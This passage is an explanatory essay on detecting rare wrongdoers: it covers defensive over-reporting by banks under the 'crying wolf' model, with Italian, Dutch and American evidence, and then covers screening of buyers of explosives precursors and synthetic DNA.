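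Hardly anyone learns of a needless report, because reports are confidential and the customer doesn't find out. *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data* (Unger and van Waarden, 2009) points out that American law also shields banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) adds that American authorities don't fine banks for reporting legal transactions, or even question such reports. One of the few mistakes to reach the newspapers concerned Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader, whom a bank wrongly reported for money laundering.

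TD Bank's offence was much worse than misjudging one customer. Its managers had held down spending on monitoring for years, and filing a few thousand extra reports wouldn't have spared it punishment. But regulators have trouble telling from outside whether a bank is diligent. Takáts notes that regulators formally punish bad procedures, and in practice judge procedures by whether the bank reported what later looked suspicious. Filing many reports is therefore an easy way for a bank to show effort.

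A bank that cares only about its own costs will report a customer when

$$\text{chance of guilt} \times \text{chance that a miss comes to light} \times \text{penalty} > \text{cost of a report}$$

Suppose a report costs $200 in staff time, a missed launderer has a 1% chance of being discovered, and the penalty would be $10 million. The bank would then save money on average by reporting anyone with more than a 0.2% chance of being guilty, or one in 500. The flagged customers of the hypothetical bank in the first section had a 0.9% chance, so the bank would report all 10,089 of them without any review. If the penalty were $1 billion, the threshold would fall to one in 50,000, and it would be worth reporting even the bank's average customer, who has a one in 10,000 chance of being a launderer.

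Real penalties aren't set per customer, so this exaggerates the pressure to report. Still, the bank decides how much suspicion warrants a report by weighing the penalty against the paperwork, without considering the harm to an honest customer.

### The "crying wolf" model

Takáts turned this reasoning into the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement, and added the effect on investigators. The model follows a single transfer, which may or may not be laundering:

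1. The bank decides whether to pay for monitoring.
2. If it monitors, it sees a signal that is either suspicious or reassuring, and sometimes wrong.
3. It decides whether to report.
4. The government sees only whether the bank reported, and chooses how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

The fourth step matters most. A bank can't fit everything it knows about a customer on a short form, and nobody can reconstruct that knowledge years later in court. The government therefore can't tell a well-founded report from a defensive one, so it can't punish banks for filing defensive reports.

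Investigators in the model have limited capacity in the sense that thoroughness gets expensive quickly. Let *I* be the chance that the government discovers the truth about a transfer. Reaching that chance costs *kI*², so doubling it costs four times as much. If *p* is the chance that the transfer is laundering and *V* is the value of prosecuting a launderer, the government's best choice is

$$I = \frac{pV}{2k}$$

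It investigates in proportion to its suspicion, and its suspicion depends on what a report tells it.

Takáts's model is algebraic, so this example uses invented numbers that satisfy its conditions. Of 100,000 transfers, 1,000 are laundering. The bank's signal has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Monitoring a transfer costs the bank 1 unit, and filing a report costs another 1. For the government, *V* is 2,000 and *k* is 100.

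If the bank monitors transfers and reports only the suspicious ones, it files 10,800 reports, of which 900 involve laundering. A reported transfer then has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, compared with 0.11% for an unreported one. The government therefore learns the truth about 83% of reported transfers and 1.1% of the others.

The fine has to be large enough to make the bank monitor at all. Monitoring costs 1 unit per transfer, plus the cost of reporting the 10.8% that look suspicious. In return, the bank avoids fines on the launderings it reports. The lowest fine that makes this worthwhile is

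$$F_{\min} = \frac{\text{monitoring cost} + \text{flag rate} \times \text{report cost}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} \times I_{\text{unreported}}} = \frac{1 + 0.108}{0.01 \times 0.9 \times 0.0112} \approx 11{,}000$$

The fine also has an upper limit. Take a transfer that looks harmless. It has a 0.11% chance of being laundering after all, and a 1.1% chance that the government will find out. Together these make about one chance in 80,000 of a fine. The bank will stay silent only if the fine is less than 80,000 times the cost of a report:

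$$F_{\max} = \frac{\text{report cost}}{p_{\text{unreported}} \times I_{\text{unreported}}} = \frac{1}{0.00112 \times 0.0112} \approx 80{,}000$$

Above that level, the bank does best by reporting everything.

| Fine, in multiples of the cost of one report | What the bank does | Share of launderings prosecuted |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,200 | Doesn't monitor or report | 10% |
| About 1,200 to 11,000 | No settled outcome | – |
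| About 11,000 to 80,000 | Monitors, and reports suspicious transfers | 75% |
| Above about 80,000 | Monitors, and reports every transfer | 10% |

If the fine is between about 1,200 and 11,000, it is high enough to make the bank monitor transfers as long as the government often investigates the unreported ones. But once the bank monitors, the government investigates unreported transfers less often, and the fine is again too weak to make the bank monitor.

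In this example, the government learns the truth about 10,000 transfers whether the bank reports selectively or reports everything. If the bank reports selectively, 9,000 of those are transfers it found suspicious, and the government prosecutes 751 launderers. If the bank reports everything, the government is in effect picking 10,000 transfers at random. It then prosecutes 100 launderers, no more than it would with no reports, although the bank has paid for 100,000 reports.

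Suspicion comes in degrees, so as fines rose, a real bank would gradually start reporting weaker suspicions, and its reports would become less informative. Takáts calls the resulting rise and fall in prosecutions an "information Laffer curve", after the curve that relates tax rates to revenue.

The model also assumes that investigators use reports only to find targets, whereas American investigators mostly use them to look up people they already suspect. Extra reports interfere less with this use, because an agent who looks up one suspect doesn't have to read the millions of other reports. The agent may even benefit from a report that a nervous bank filed on a customer it barely suspected. In that case, over-reporting mainly burdens banks and their customers. The dilution that Takáts describes does the most harm where investigators depend on reports to find people they don't already know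 about.

### Lower fines, or a charge for each report

The most obvious remedy is to bring fines back below the upper limit. Takáts also suggests a "safe harbour", a period during which supervisors promise not to fine banks that report well.

A less obvious remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. Every report makes the others slightly less useful, and a fee makes the bank take that into account. In the example, increasing the cost of a report from 1 to 2 raises the upper limit on fines from 80,000 to about 159,000 but the lower limit only from 11,000 to 12,000. The government is then much more likely to set a fine that works. It could return the money to the industry as a whole, since the fee is meant to change behaviour. When Takáts extended the model to allow for degrees of suspicion, a fee was generally necessary to get the best result.

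Cheaper reporting has the opposite effect. If filing a report in the example cost less than about an eighth as much as monitoring, the upper limit on the fine would fall below the lower limit, and no fine could make the bank both watch its customers and stay selective. Takáts warned in 2006 that new technology would probably cut the cost of reporting, and argued for raising fees to compensate.

The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government puts more effort into investigating more harmful crimes, which makes a fine more likely, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. On this reasoning, raising fines after the September 11 attacks was an understandable mistake.

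To follow this advice, a regulator must know which side of the peak it is on. Banks do neglect monitoring when that seems cheaper, as TD Bank did, and lower fines would make the neglect worse.

### The American evidence

Takáts compared the model with American data from about 1996 to 2004. By one estimate, fines and restitution for money laundering grew sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file suspicious activity reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. In the late 1990s, banks filed about 20,000 more reports each year than the year before. After 2001, the annual increase was about 45,000. But federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable.

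In 2005 FinCEN expressed concern that institutions seemed increasingly convinced they could avoid scrutiny by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

These figures fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it. They are totals for one country over less than a decade, and in that time the September 11 attacks changed what federal investigators worked on. Prosecutors may also have charged launderers with other crimes, which would remove them from the count. Prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN issued its first fines for missing reports, although other penalties were already rising. A better test would compare banks that came under pressure with similar banks that didn't.

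### What happened when inspectors visited Italian banks

*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) ran such a test with data from the Bank of Italy and the Italian financial intelligence unit. It followed 736 banks through 2012 and 2013, when inspectors visited 325 of them. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which measures how much each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before the visit to the quarter after, then subtracts the change at uninspected banks over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that changed reporting equally at all banks. The study's preferred version also gave more weight to uninspected banks that resembled the inspected ones in size, location, type and past reporting.

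An inspection raised reporting by about 3.6 reports per quarter, or 18%. The intelligence unit rates each report's risk from 0 to 5, and the increase was split almost evenly, with about 1.6 more reports rated 0 to 2 and 1.7 more rated 3 to 5. In the model's extreme case, most of the extra reports would have been junk. The share of high-rated reports rose by three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

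An inspection with no consequences added about one report, which could be chance, and a reprimand, fine or other official action added another four. So banks did respond to pressure, as Takáts assumed, but the quality of their reports did not fall.

After an inspection, banks filed 17% more reports that they labelled high-risk but only 7% more that they labelled low-risk. The intelligence unit's ratings don't show this shift towards high-risk reports. Gara and colleagues suggest that banks may have believed they were finding riskier transactions, or may have wanted to give that impression.

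The risk ratings come from an algorithm and the unit's analysts, so they reflect how suspicious a report looked to the authorities. *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) adds data on what investigators did next. It finds that reports that mattered to investigations also increased, and it finds some signs that banks had become better at screening as well as more diligent. This is the strongest study of the question, but inspectors didn't choose banks at random, so some unmeasured difference between banks could explain part of the result.

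The Italian study is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting until the fine reaches its upper limit. Half of the banks were filing two reports a quarter or fewer, and many of the interventions were only letters. These banks were probably still below that limit, where more pressure also produces more good reports in the model. The study provides little evidence about how a $3 billion penalty affects a bank that already files thousands of reports.

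### More false alarms, fewer misses?

dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022), in *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, reached a gloomier conclusion about Italy. They studied the years 2009 to 2012, just after Italian law began asking banks to judge each customer's risk instead of mechanically applying set criteria. Legislators hoped that this would reduce needless reports.

In their model, a bank weighs the evidence for and against each customer and reports those above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold produces more false reports and fewer misses. It also affects how many people try to launder money, because a would-be launderer compares the risk of being reported with the risk that honest customers run. In the terms used here, laundering pays when

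$$\text{extra profit} > \text{sanction} \times (\text{sensitivity} - \text{false-positive rate})$$

If banks reported everyone, staying honest would not protect a customer from being reported, so the reports would deter nobody. The reporting threshold that best deters laundering generally differs from the one that produces the fewest errors, so a country may have to accept more false reports to get more deterrence.

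dalla Pellegrina and colleagues estimated that banks lowered their threshold every year. The intelligence unit dismissed 7.5% of the reports it analysed in 2008, 20.7% in 2009 and 13.1% in 2010. The rate then fell to 4.0% in 2011 and 5.4% in 2012, which they attribute to a new computer system at the unit. They conclude that false reports rose and that misses probably fell.

The evidence that banks missed fewer launderers is thin. The paper had no data on missed launderers and derived that result from its model. It also estimated the reporting threshold from the number of reports relative to recorded crime, so the fall in the threshold largely restates the increase in reports. The dismissal rates are more informative, but they suggest a temporary surge while banks learned a new system.

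That helps reconcile the two Italian studies. Dalla Pellegrina and colleagues looked at all banks during the upheaval after a change in the law, while Gara and colleagues compared inspected with uninspected banks, mostly after the upheaval had ended. Banks can over-react to a new rule and still respond sensibly to an inspection.

### The Netherlands before and after large penalties

Around 2005 the Netherlands seemed to have avoided defensive reporting altogether. Unger and van Waarden compared it with the United States, which had also moved from fixed reporting rules towards judgments of risk. American banks' reports roughly quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, from 163,000 to 649,000. Dutch reports, excluding those from money-transfer firms, halved from 50,631 in 2005 to 25,093 in 2007, while Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from 113 in 2004 to 427 in 2007.

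American regulators were fining banks tens of millions of dollars, while the maximum Dutch fine was €150,000 and Dutch prosecutors settled most cases for between €175 and €11,250. Unger and van Waarden saw this difference as support for Takáts, but they doubted that the United States could simply copy the Dutch approach. They attributed the high American fines to a legal culture of harsh punishment and frequent lawsuits, in which businesses are routinely cautious.

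However, the comparison has other explanations. In 2005 the Netherlands also raised the threshold for automatic bank reports from €10,000 to €15,000, which would have cut reporting regardless of what banks feared. The Dutch intelligence unit could also check reports against police and tax records, so better use of the same reports may account for some of the convictions.

The pressure on Dutch banks later increased. ING settled with prosecutors for €775 million in 2018, and ABN AMRO settled for €480 million in 2021. *From recovery to balance*, a 2022 review by the Dutch central bank (De Nederlandsche Bank), gives the number of reports in those years, and Unger and van Waarden give the figures for 2007.

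| Year | Transactions reported by Dutch banks | Declared suspicious by the intelligence unit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 5,900 | 2,848 | 48% |
| 2017 | 22,789 | 4,163 | 18% |
| 2018 | 67,524 | 15,437 | 23% |
| 2019 | 147,952 | 12,919 | 9% |
| 2020 | 245,143 | 40,382 | 16% |
| 2021 | 262,991 | 47,325 | 18% |

Reports increased more than elevenfold between 2017 and 2021, as we would expect if banks feared large penalties. But the share declared suspicious was the same at the end of that period as at the start, so the additional 240,000 reports were about as likely to be declared suspicious as the original 23,000. The share had fallen from 48% to 18% earlier, before either settlement, so those penalties can't explain the fall.

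The unit's decisions may overstate how useful the reports are. It declares many transactions suspicious because a name matches one in police or prosecutors' files, and a computer can check for matches in any number of reports. Weak reports should cause more trouble at the stages that need people. Dutch convictions for money laundering rose from about 600 in 2016 to about 1,100 in 2020, far more slowly than reports, and banks complained to De Nederlandsche Bank that their reports hardly ever led to criminal proceedings. Many of those convictions will have had other origins, so they don't measure the quality of the reports, but their slower growth suggests that investigators couldn't use most of what they received.

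These studies support the claim that pressure makes banks report more, but they don't establish that real fines have passed the point at which the reports as a whole become less useful. Almost any single result is consistent with usefulness first rising and then falling as fines grow, and nobody has measured where it peaks. To find the peak, researchers would need to compare similar banks under moderate and very heavy penalties and follow their reports to court.

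### Who pays for caution

Banks have to do the paperwork. FinCEN once estimated that a compliance officer needs between half an hour and three hours to complete a report, according to Takáts. At that rate, the 4.8 million reports that American firms filed in fiscal 2025 would take 2.4 to 14.4 million hours, or the work of roughly 1,200 to 7,200 full-time staff. Most of the labour goes into handling alerts and checking customers before any report is written. In 2021 the four largest Dutch banks had more than 10,000 full-time staff working against money laundering and terrorist financing, at a cost of over €1.1 billion, or 8% of their administrative costs. They spent about a quarter of that money on fixing past failures.

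Heavy reporting leaves the authorities with backlogs. In 2011 the Italian unit received more reports than it analysed, and the gap equalled 37% of that year's reports from financial firms, up from 8% in 2008. It had warned the year before that delays were making it hard to catch suspicious money in time. The new computer system brought the gap back to 8% in 2012. FIU-the Netherlands' *Annual review 2024* shows that reports from all kinds of firms rose from over 2 million to almost 3.5 million in a year, while the number of transactions declared suspicious fell by a third, from 180,578 to 118,408.

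Customers can lose their accounts. The four largest Dutch banks stopped serving about 7,700 customers in 2021 because of money-laundering or terrorist-financing risks, and turned away very roughly 7,000 applicants for the same reason. The closures affected 0.02% of private customers and 0.17% of business customers, so a business was about eight times as likely as a private customer to lose its account. De Nederlandsche Bank found no sign that banks were excluding whole categories of customer, but reported growing numbers of complaints and court cases.

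Nobody knows how many of the 7,700 were innocent. The bank doesn't have to prove anything before it closes an account, and its incentives are as lopsided as when it decides whether to report. It can be penalized for keeping a customer who turns out to be a launderer, but it loses only the profit on the account if it drops an honest one. The customer can lose much more, because it is hard to receive wages or run a business without a bank. The decision is also hard to contest, because the bank isn't allowed to tell the customer what it suspects.

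The Dutch national audit office has raised the same concern. It found that money laundering checks cost banks huge sums and had major consequences for customers, and that it was unclear whether the checks worked, according to Dutch News' *Banks urged to focus money laundering checks on high risk cases* (2026). It estimated that €15 billion to €20 billion is laundered in the country each year.

### Making it safer not to report

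American regulators have tried to reduce the pressure without cutting fines. In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank regulators issued guidance on what the existing rules require. A bank does not have to file a report merely because a customer's cash transactions come close to $10,000, if it has no reason to suspect an attempt to avoid the reporting threshold. It also does not have to document a decision not to file or, after filing a report, carry out a separate review to see whether the suspicious activity has continued.

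The point about documentation bears on Takáts's model. If an analyst must write a justification for closing a case, closing it takes nearly as much work as reporting it, and reporting is safer. Dropping that paperwork makes closing a case easier, which discourages reporting much as a fee would, without charging banks anything. But the guidance leaves the penalties for missing a launderer unchanged, so a cautious bank may well keep its written justifications in case an examiner or prosecutor asks for them years later.

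FinCEN's proposal of April 2026 goes further by seeking to judge banks' programmes on whether they are effective. This could help a bank that files fewer but better reports, if examiners can recognise such a bank. They can hardly do so unless investigators tell them which reports were useful, so K2 Integrity's complaint that the proposal omits this feedback is serious. De Nederlandsche Bank has likewise asked the Dutch financial intelligence unit to tell banks why it finds particular transactions suspicious. It also suggested that the law should require banks to report only "suspicious" transactions rather than all "unusual" ones. None of these changes would penalise a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

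## Can sellers of dangerous materials spot the rare buyer who means harm?

Sellers of chemicals and synthetic DNA have an advantage over banks. Criminal money looks like any other money, but only some substances and gene sequences can do serious harm, and governments can list them. A seller can therefore check whether an order contains a listed item, in addition to checking who is ordering and why.

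| | Item screening | Buyer screening |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives precursors | Is the product on the list, and how concentrated is it? | Does the customer have a licence or a relevant trade, and does their explanation make sense? |
| Synthetic DNA | Does the sequence match part of a dangerous organism or toxin? | Who is the customer, where do they work, and what is the research for? |

Item screening does the same job as a content classifier and can be nearly always right. Buyer screening is harder because, like an intent classifier, it tries to judge what a person means to do. Sellers have caught at least one would-be bomber by screening buyers, but European authorities don't seem to publish how many innocent buyers the sellers report.

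### The European rules on explosives precursors

Many household and garden products contain chemicals that can also be used to make bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 on the marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), which has applied since February 2021, divides these chemicals into two groups.

The more dangerous chemicals are "restricted" above a set concentration. Members of the public may not buy, own or use them at that strength, unless their country runs a licensing scheme. Professionals may buy them for their work. Anyone may buy the other listed chemicals, which are called "reportable". Sellers must report suspicious purchases of both kinds.

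The ban on public sales relies almost entirely on screening items. A shop assistant doesn't have to guess what a customer is planning, because the ban applies to bombers and hobbyists alike. Sellers screen the buyer when a customer claims to be a professional. They must then ask for proof of identity, the customer's trade and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the trade. They keep these details for 18 months so that police and inspectors can see them.

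European lawmakers had learned from the previous law, which applied from 2014 and never defined a professional. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2018), terrorists had bought restricted chemicals by falsely claiming to be professional users. The old law also let countries permit sales of some restricted chemicals to anyone, as long as the shop recorded the purchase. The Commission dropped that option because registration neither deterred criminals nor prevented them from buying, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2018)209* (2018). A register of buyers helps police who already have a suspect, much as old bank reports do, but it gives nobody a reason to suspect one buyer more than another.

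A statement of intended use has a similar weakness if the seller only files it. Honest and dishonest customers can both fill in a form, so a completed form has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The statement becomes useful when the seller knows the trade well enough to notice a wrong answer, or asks a follow-up question that an impostor can't answer.

The regulation defines a suspicious transaction as one where the seller has reasonable grounds, considering all relevant factors, to suspect that the buyer intends to make explosives illegally. The seller must report it within 24 hours of deciding it is suspicious, to a national contact point that is open day and night. The seller may also refuse the sale, but doesn't have to. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) explain that this is because staff shouldn't have to confront a customer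 who may be dangerous.

Under this definition, flagging a teenager who wants to make firecrackers in a shed counts as a correct detection, but it would be a false alarm in an estimate of how often sellers catch terrorists. The base rate of buyers who fit the definition could be very different from the base rate of terrorists.

### What makes a purchase suspicious

The regulation lists five kinds of behaviour that should put a seller on guard. The customer

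- seems unclear about what the product is for
- is unfamiliar with that use, or can't explain it plausibly
- wants quantities, combinations or concentrations that are uncommon for legitimate use
- won't prove their identity, address or professional status
- insists on an unusual way of paying, such as a large amount of cash.

The Commission's guidelines add a few more warning signs, including nervousness, refusing a suitable alternative product and asking for odd packaging or delivery. The Commission developed its list with governments and the chemical industry from past suspicious transactions. It hasn't published how often each sign appeared among ordinary customers, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio from the list.

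Suppose shops make 1,000,000 sales of listed products in a year, two of them to people who plan to make a bomb. A warning sign appears in half of the bombers' purchases and in one in 200 of everyone else's. Staff will see the sign in about 5,000 harmless purchases for each one made by a bomber, so only 0.02% of the purchases that show it are a bomber's. If there were a second sign, equally strong and independent of the first, that share would rise to about 2% among purchases that show both.

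The official signs are unlikely to be independent of each other, though. A beginner buying supplies for a new hobby may be nervous, vague about the purpose and ignorant of the handling instructions, all because of inexperience. An unusual combination of products is probably better evidence, because inexperience doesn't explain it so easily.

The European Commission's guidelines leave sellers to weigh the warning signs. A single sign should raise a seller's attention but does not necessarily require a report, though in some cases one sign is enough to justify one. The guidelines also describe a suspicious transaction as one that "deviates from ordinary expectations or interactions". A cashier can apply this description more easily than the legal definition, but it sets a much lower bar. The law requires grounds to suspect harmful intent, and strangeness alone rarely provides them because most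 unusual purchases have an innocent explanation.

Shops and online marketplaces may also search their sales automatically, for example for combinations of products or several purchases by one customer. The Commission recommends that trained staff review the results, and that sellers and authorities set up a "feedback loop" so that sellers can improve their searches. Banks have asked for this kind of feedback for years. Another part of the list of warning signs is available only to a committee of officials and industry representatives. This secrecy makes it harder for bombers to avoid the signs, but it also keeps outside researchers from easily testing them.

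### A hundred reports a year

The most detailed figures come from the Netherlands, where *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven* (Kruize and Gruter, 2021) reviewed the explosives precursors law for the justice ministry's research centre. From 2017 to 2020, the police unit that deals with homemade explosives registered 413 reports. Of these, 407 concerned suspicious transactions, or roughly 100 a year, and six concerned theft or loss.

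This is a tiny number compared with the millions of unusual payments that Dutch firms report each year. A police unit can look into two reports a week, even if nearly all of them are false alarms. Banks report so much that useful reports may be overlooked, but with chemical sellers the greater worry is that nobody reports the guilty buyer.

The share of reports that can be right also depends on how many buyers mean harm. Suppose ten people a year in the Netherlands bought listed chemicals to make explosives, and each was reported at most once. Then at most 10% of 100 reports could be right, and with only one such buyer, at most 1% could. The true number of such buyers is unknown, and it depends on whether we count only terrorists or other criminals too. Dutch criminals have long used homemade explosives to blow up cash machines, so illegal manufacture is more common there than terrorism alone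 would suggest.

Some sellers told Kruize and Gruter that they filed dozens of reports a year, and others spoke of hundreds. If they were right, the police should have received far more than 100. Most of the sellers' reports may have concerned chemicals used to make drugs. Firms send reports about drug and explosives chemicals to the same office, which forwards only the relevant ones to the explosives unit. Sellers may also have exaggerated. Either way, the police figure can't be used as a flag rate for Dutch shops, because it leaves out reports the office didn't forward.

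Later numbers are no higher. The Dutch justice minister counted 68 suspicious transactions in 2022 by early November, according to answers to members of the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA)*, 2022). Of these, 12 involved restricted chemicals, 36 involved reportable ones and 20 involved substances in neither group. In those 20 cases, the item alone gave the seller no legal reason to pay attention, so something about the buyer or the order must have raised suspicion. Staff could not have spotted these transactions from a list of chemicals, which is a good argument for training them to look at the customer as well.

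It is hard to tell whether the staff were right. The European Commission found in 2018 that accurate data on precursor controls were rarely available, even on the number of suspicious transactions. Without that number, nobody can calculate the share of reports that led to an arrest, let alone the share that concerned a bomber. Member states told the Commission that reports had increased, and it counted this as evidence that the detection of threats had improved. But reports also rise when sellers become more nervous, as happened with banks.

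Britain tightened its own rules in October 2023, after a review prompted by the bombings at Manchester Arena and Parsons Green. A firm that sells the most dangerous precursors to another business must now satisfy itself that the purchase is reasonably connected with the buyer's business. All sellers must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* (2023) puts the cost at about £0.6 million over ten years, which preventing one attack would repay many times over. It doesn't give the number of reports or put a value on the benefits, so the case for the rules rests on how much harm an attack would do and how little the checks cost.

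That is a reasonable case, and it doesn't require high precision. If police spend £500 looking into each report and one in 10,000 prevents a bombing, each bombing prevented costs £5 million, which most people would think well spent. This calculation leaves out the harm to the other 9,999 customers, which nobody seems to have measured. A police visit does an innocent customer much more harm than a discreet database check, which does very little.

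The European Commission is evaluating the 2019 regulation, according to its page *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025). A public consultation ended in June 2025. The evaluation could supply the missing numbers, because the Commission adopted a programme in 2020 that sets out which data to collect and how often.

### Taking the item off the shelf

The evidence for restricting items is somewhat better than for spotting buyers. Twelve national authorities, 70% of those that sent the European Commission an assessment, said that the public's access to precursors had clearly fallen under the first European law. Some manufacturers stopped making restricted products, and some shops stopped selling them even where the law still allowed it. In the Netherlands, many firms changed their product range from 2014, two years before the Dutch law took effect, and the government told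 the lower house of parliament that the most dangerous precursors had been very hard to get ever since.

These are mostly the opinions of officials responsible for the policy. Attacks with homemade explosives, and deaths from them, still rose after 2013. That doesn't show that the restrictions failed, because those years included a wave of terrorism and nobody knows how many bombs people would have made without the restrictions. But an authority can visit shops to check whether the materials are harder to get, which it can't do to check whether sellers recognize buyers who mean harm.

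Restrictions also keep the product from people with harmless uses for it, and licences are meant to reduce this problem. An official considers the applicant's need, the alternatives, the storage arrangements and any criminal record, and has far more time than a cashier. The European Commission found that the share of applications granted ranged from 1% in one country to 86% in another. Differences in how dangerous the applicants were are very unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some countries granted a licence unless they had a reason to refuse, while others refused by default.

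In the Dutch scheme, a refusal may have little to do with suspicion. Kruize and Gruter counted 21 applications from 20 people in four years, of which the inspectorate granted 11. Most of the refusals were for one chemical, usually because a public health institute advised that a weaker product would be enough. Officials were judging the product, so they learned nothing about the applicant's intentions by refusing. Another 54 people asked the inspectorate to prepare the background check that applicants need but never applied. Some may have had something to hide, and others may have found a substitute or given up on the paperwork, but the figures don't show which.

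### Testing the people at the till

Auditors can measure sellers' sensitivity without waiting for a real bomber by sending in someone who poses as one. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an American study of precursor controls, lists such "mystery shopping" among the ways to audit retailers.

Journalists have informally tested sellers. In 2022 the Dutch broadcaster Omroep Brabant reported how easily it had bought ingredients for explosives. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that the reporters had apparently bought only reportable goods, which anyone may buy, but accepted that staff training needed continued attention. The government had responded similarly to an earlier television programme, whose makers had also bought products that were legal to sell.

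The minister had a point, because a reporter who leaves the shop with a legal product has shown only that the product is for sale. The law required staff to report suspicious purchases, and the reporter couldn't see whether they did so afterwards. If the reporter behaved like an ordinary customer, staff had nothing suspicious to notice. A better test would use actors who show some of the official warning signs, then check with the national contact point how many reports arrived. It would also include actors who show no signs, or only innocent awkwardness, so that a shop couldn't pass by reporting everybody.

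Tests suggest that shop staff often break even a rule that requires no judgement, the ban on selling corrosive products to under-age buyers. In February 2025 trading-standards officers in the English county of Gloucestershire sent under-age volunteers to buy these products, and eight out of ten shops sold them, according to JoTS's *Shops fail corrosive test purchases* (2025). The exercise was small and local, and it did not test whether staff report suspicious buyers. But checking a customer's age is much easier than judging whether their stated use for a chemical is plausible, so a monitoring system that depends on busy shop staff probably misses many people whom the rules, applied carefully, would catch.

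### One plot stopped and one missed

The best-known case of a chemical seller correctly suspecting a buyer is that of Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student in Texas. On February 1, 2011, a scientific supplier reported his order to the FBI. The freight company due to deliver it separately alerted the local police. According to the US Justice Department, Aldawsari had falsely claimed a connection to a university, said the chemical was for personal research, and cancelled the order when the supplier kept asking questions. FBI agents searched his flat and found other ingredients, equipment and a journal describing plans for an attack. They arrested him three weeks after the first report. In 2012, a jury convicted him of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction, and he received a life sentence.

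Item and buyer screening worked together here. The chemical was dangerous enough to justify questioning the buyer, whose answers were suspicious enough to justify a report. The FBI then gathered evidence that no seller could have had. Each stage added new information, as Taipale's multi-stage design requires.

Other suppliers had already missed Aldawsari, however, and sold him other ingredients. The sellers' sensitivity in this one plot was well below 100% if we count purchases but 100% if we count plotters, since one alert supplier was enough to detect him. Someone who needs several listed items gives sellers several chances to notice.

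Anders Breivik killed 77 people in Norway on July 22, 2011, eight of them with a car bomb in Oslo. The European Commission cites him as an example of someone who obtained explosives precursors over the internet. In December 2010, Norwegian customs, which was taking part in an international project to track trade in precursors, sent the Police Security Service a list of a few dozen people and firms that had bought from a foreign chemicals seller. The list included Breivik because of one of his online orders, worth about 120 kroner (roughly $20). The service had not followed up on the list by the day of the attack.

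The official inquiry, the 22 July Commission, concluded in 2012 that the service could have got on Breivik's trail before the attack, but that there were no grounds for saying it could and should therefore have prevented the attack. An officer who checked his name would have found a small purchase that many innocent people had also made. Whether that would have led to a closer look depends on what else the officer checked.

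We know about this list only because Breivik was on it, so its precision is easy to overestimate. If it had 50 names, one in 50 was a mass murderer, in a country of about five million people, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. But customs services in other countries were sharing similar information, and nobody would write an inquiry about a list of 50 harmless buyers. If there were 100 such lists and only this one contained a terrorist, their combined precision was one in 5,000.

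Aldawsari's case has the same limitation. It shows that a supplier can notice a would-be bomber and that a report can start an investigation in time. But we can't tell from it how many other customers the supplier reported, how many similar reports the FBI received that year, or how many plotters bought what they needed from a less suspicious seller. Without the total number of reports, we can't calculate their precision. It would be 0.1% if American sellers sent the FBI 1,000 reports in the period that produced this one arrest, but 0.001% if they sent 100,000.

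In practice, the two cases differed in the follow-up. An employee of the supplier spoke to this customer, found the answers unsatisfactory, and reported that one name with reasons. Norwegian customs passed on a list of names with no reason to suspect one more than another. Dutch investigators likewise got far more out of bank reports that explained a suspicion than out of those triggered by fixed thresholds. But 50 names can be checked within days, so the weak evidence doesn't excuse leaving the list unread for seven months.

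### How DNA companies screen orders

Biologists routinely order DNA by uploading a sequence of letters to a company, which makes the molecule and mails it to them. They use it to develop vaccines and crops, among other things. In principle, somebody could also use it to build a virus or a toxin gene without a sample of the organism.

Companies that screen their orders usually proceed in this way:

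1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known genes and organisms.
2. If the sequence closely resembles part of an organism or toxin on a control list, the software flags it.
3. A biologist decides whether the match matters. Dangerous and harmless microbes share many genes that have nothing to do with causing disease.
4. If it does matter, the company checks the customer's identity, institution and stated purpose, and may ask for evidence that a biosafety committee has approved the work.
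5. The company ships the order, refuses it or, in a serious case, contacts the authorities.

Most companies also run a basic identity check on every customer. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to screen sequences and customers.

The first three steps concern the item, and they can identify it with high precision because a good laboratory can confirm whether a sequence belongs to a listed virus. But almost all the people who order pieces of dangerous viruses study them. Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 orders a year, flags 5% of them and has one malicious customer, who places one order. At most one of the 50,000 flagged orders comes from someone who means harm, even if every flagged sequence comes from a pathogen.

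Companies rarely publish their flag rates. Industry estimates tend to be a few per cent of orders, so the 5% here is only a plausible round number. Comparing sequences by computer is cheap, and most of the expense comes from the experts who review the matches. If each of the 50,000 flags in the example took half an hour to review, the company would need about 12 full-time reviewers. At $60 an hour, they would cost $1.5 million a year, or $30 per flagged order and $1.50 per order received. That cost would matter to a firm that sells short, cheap pieces of DNA, especially if its competitors didn't screen their orders.

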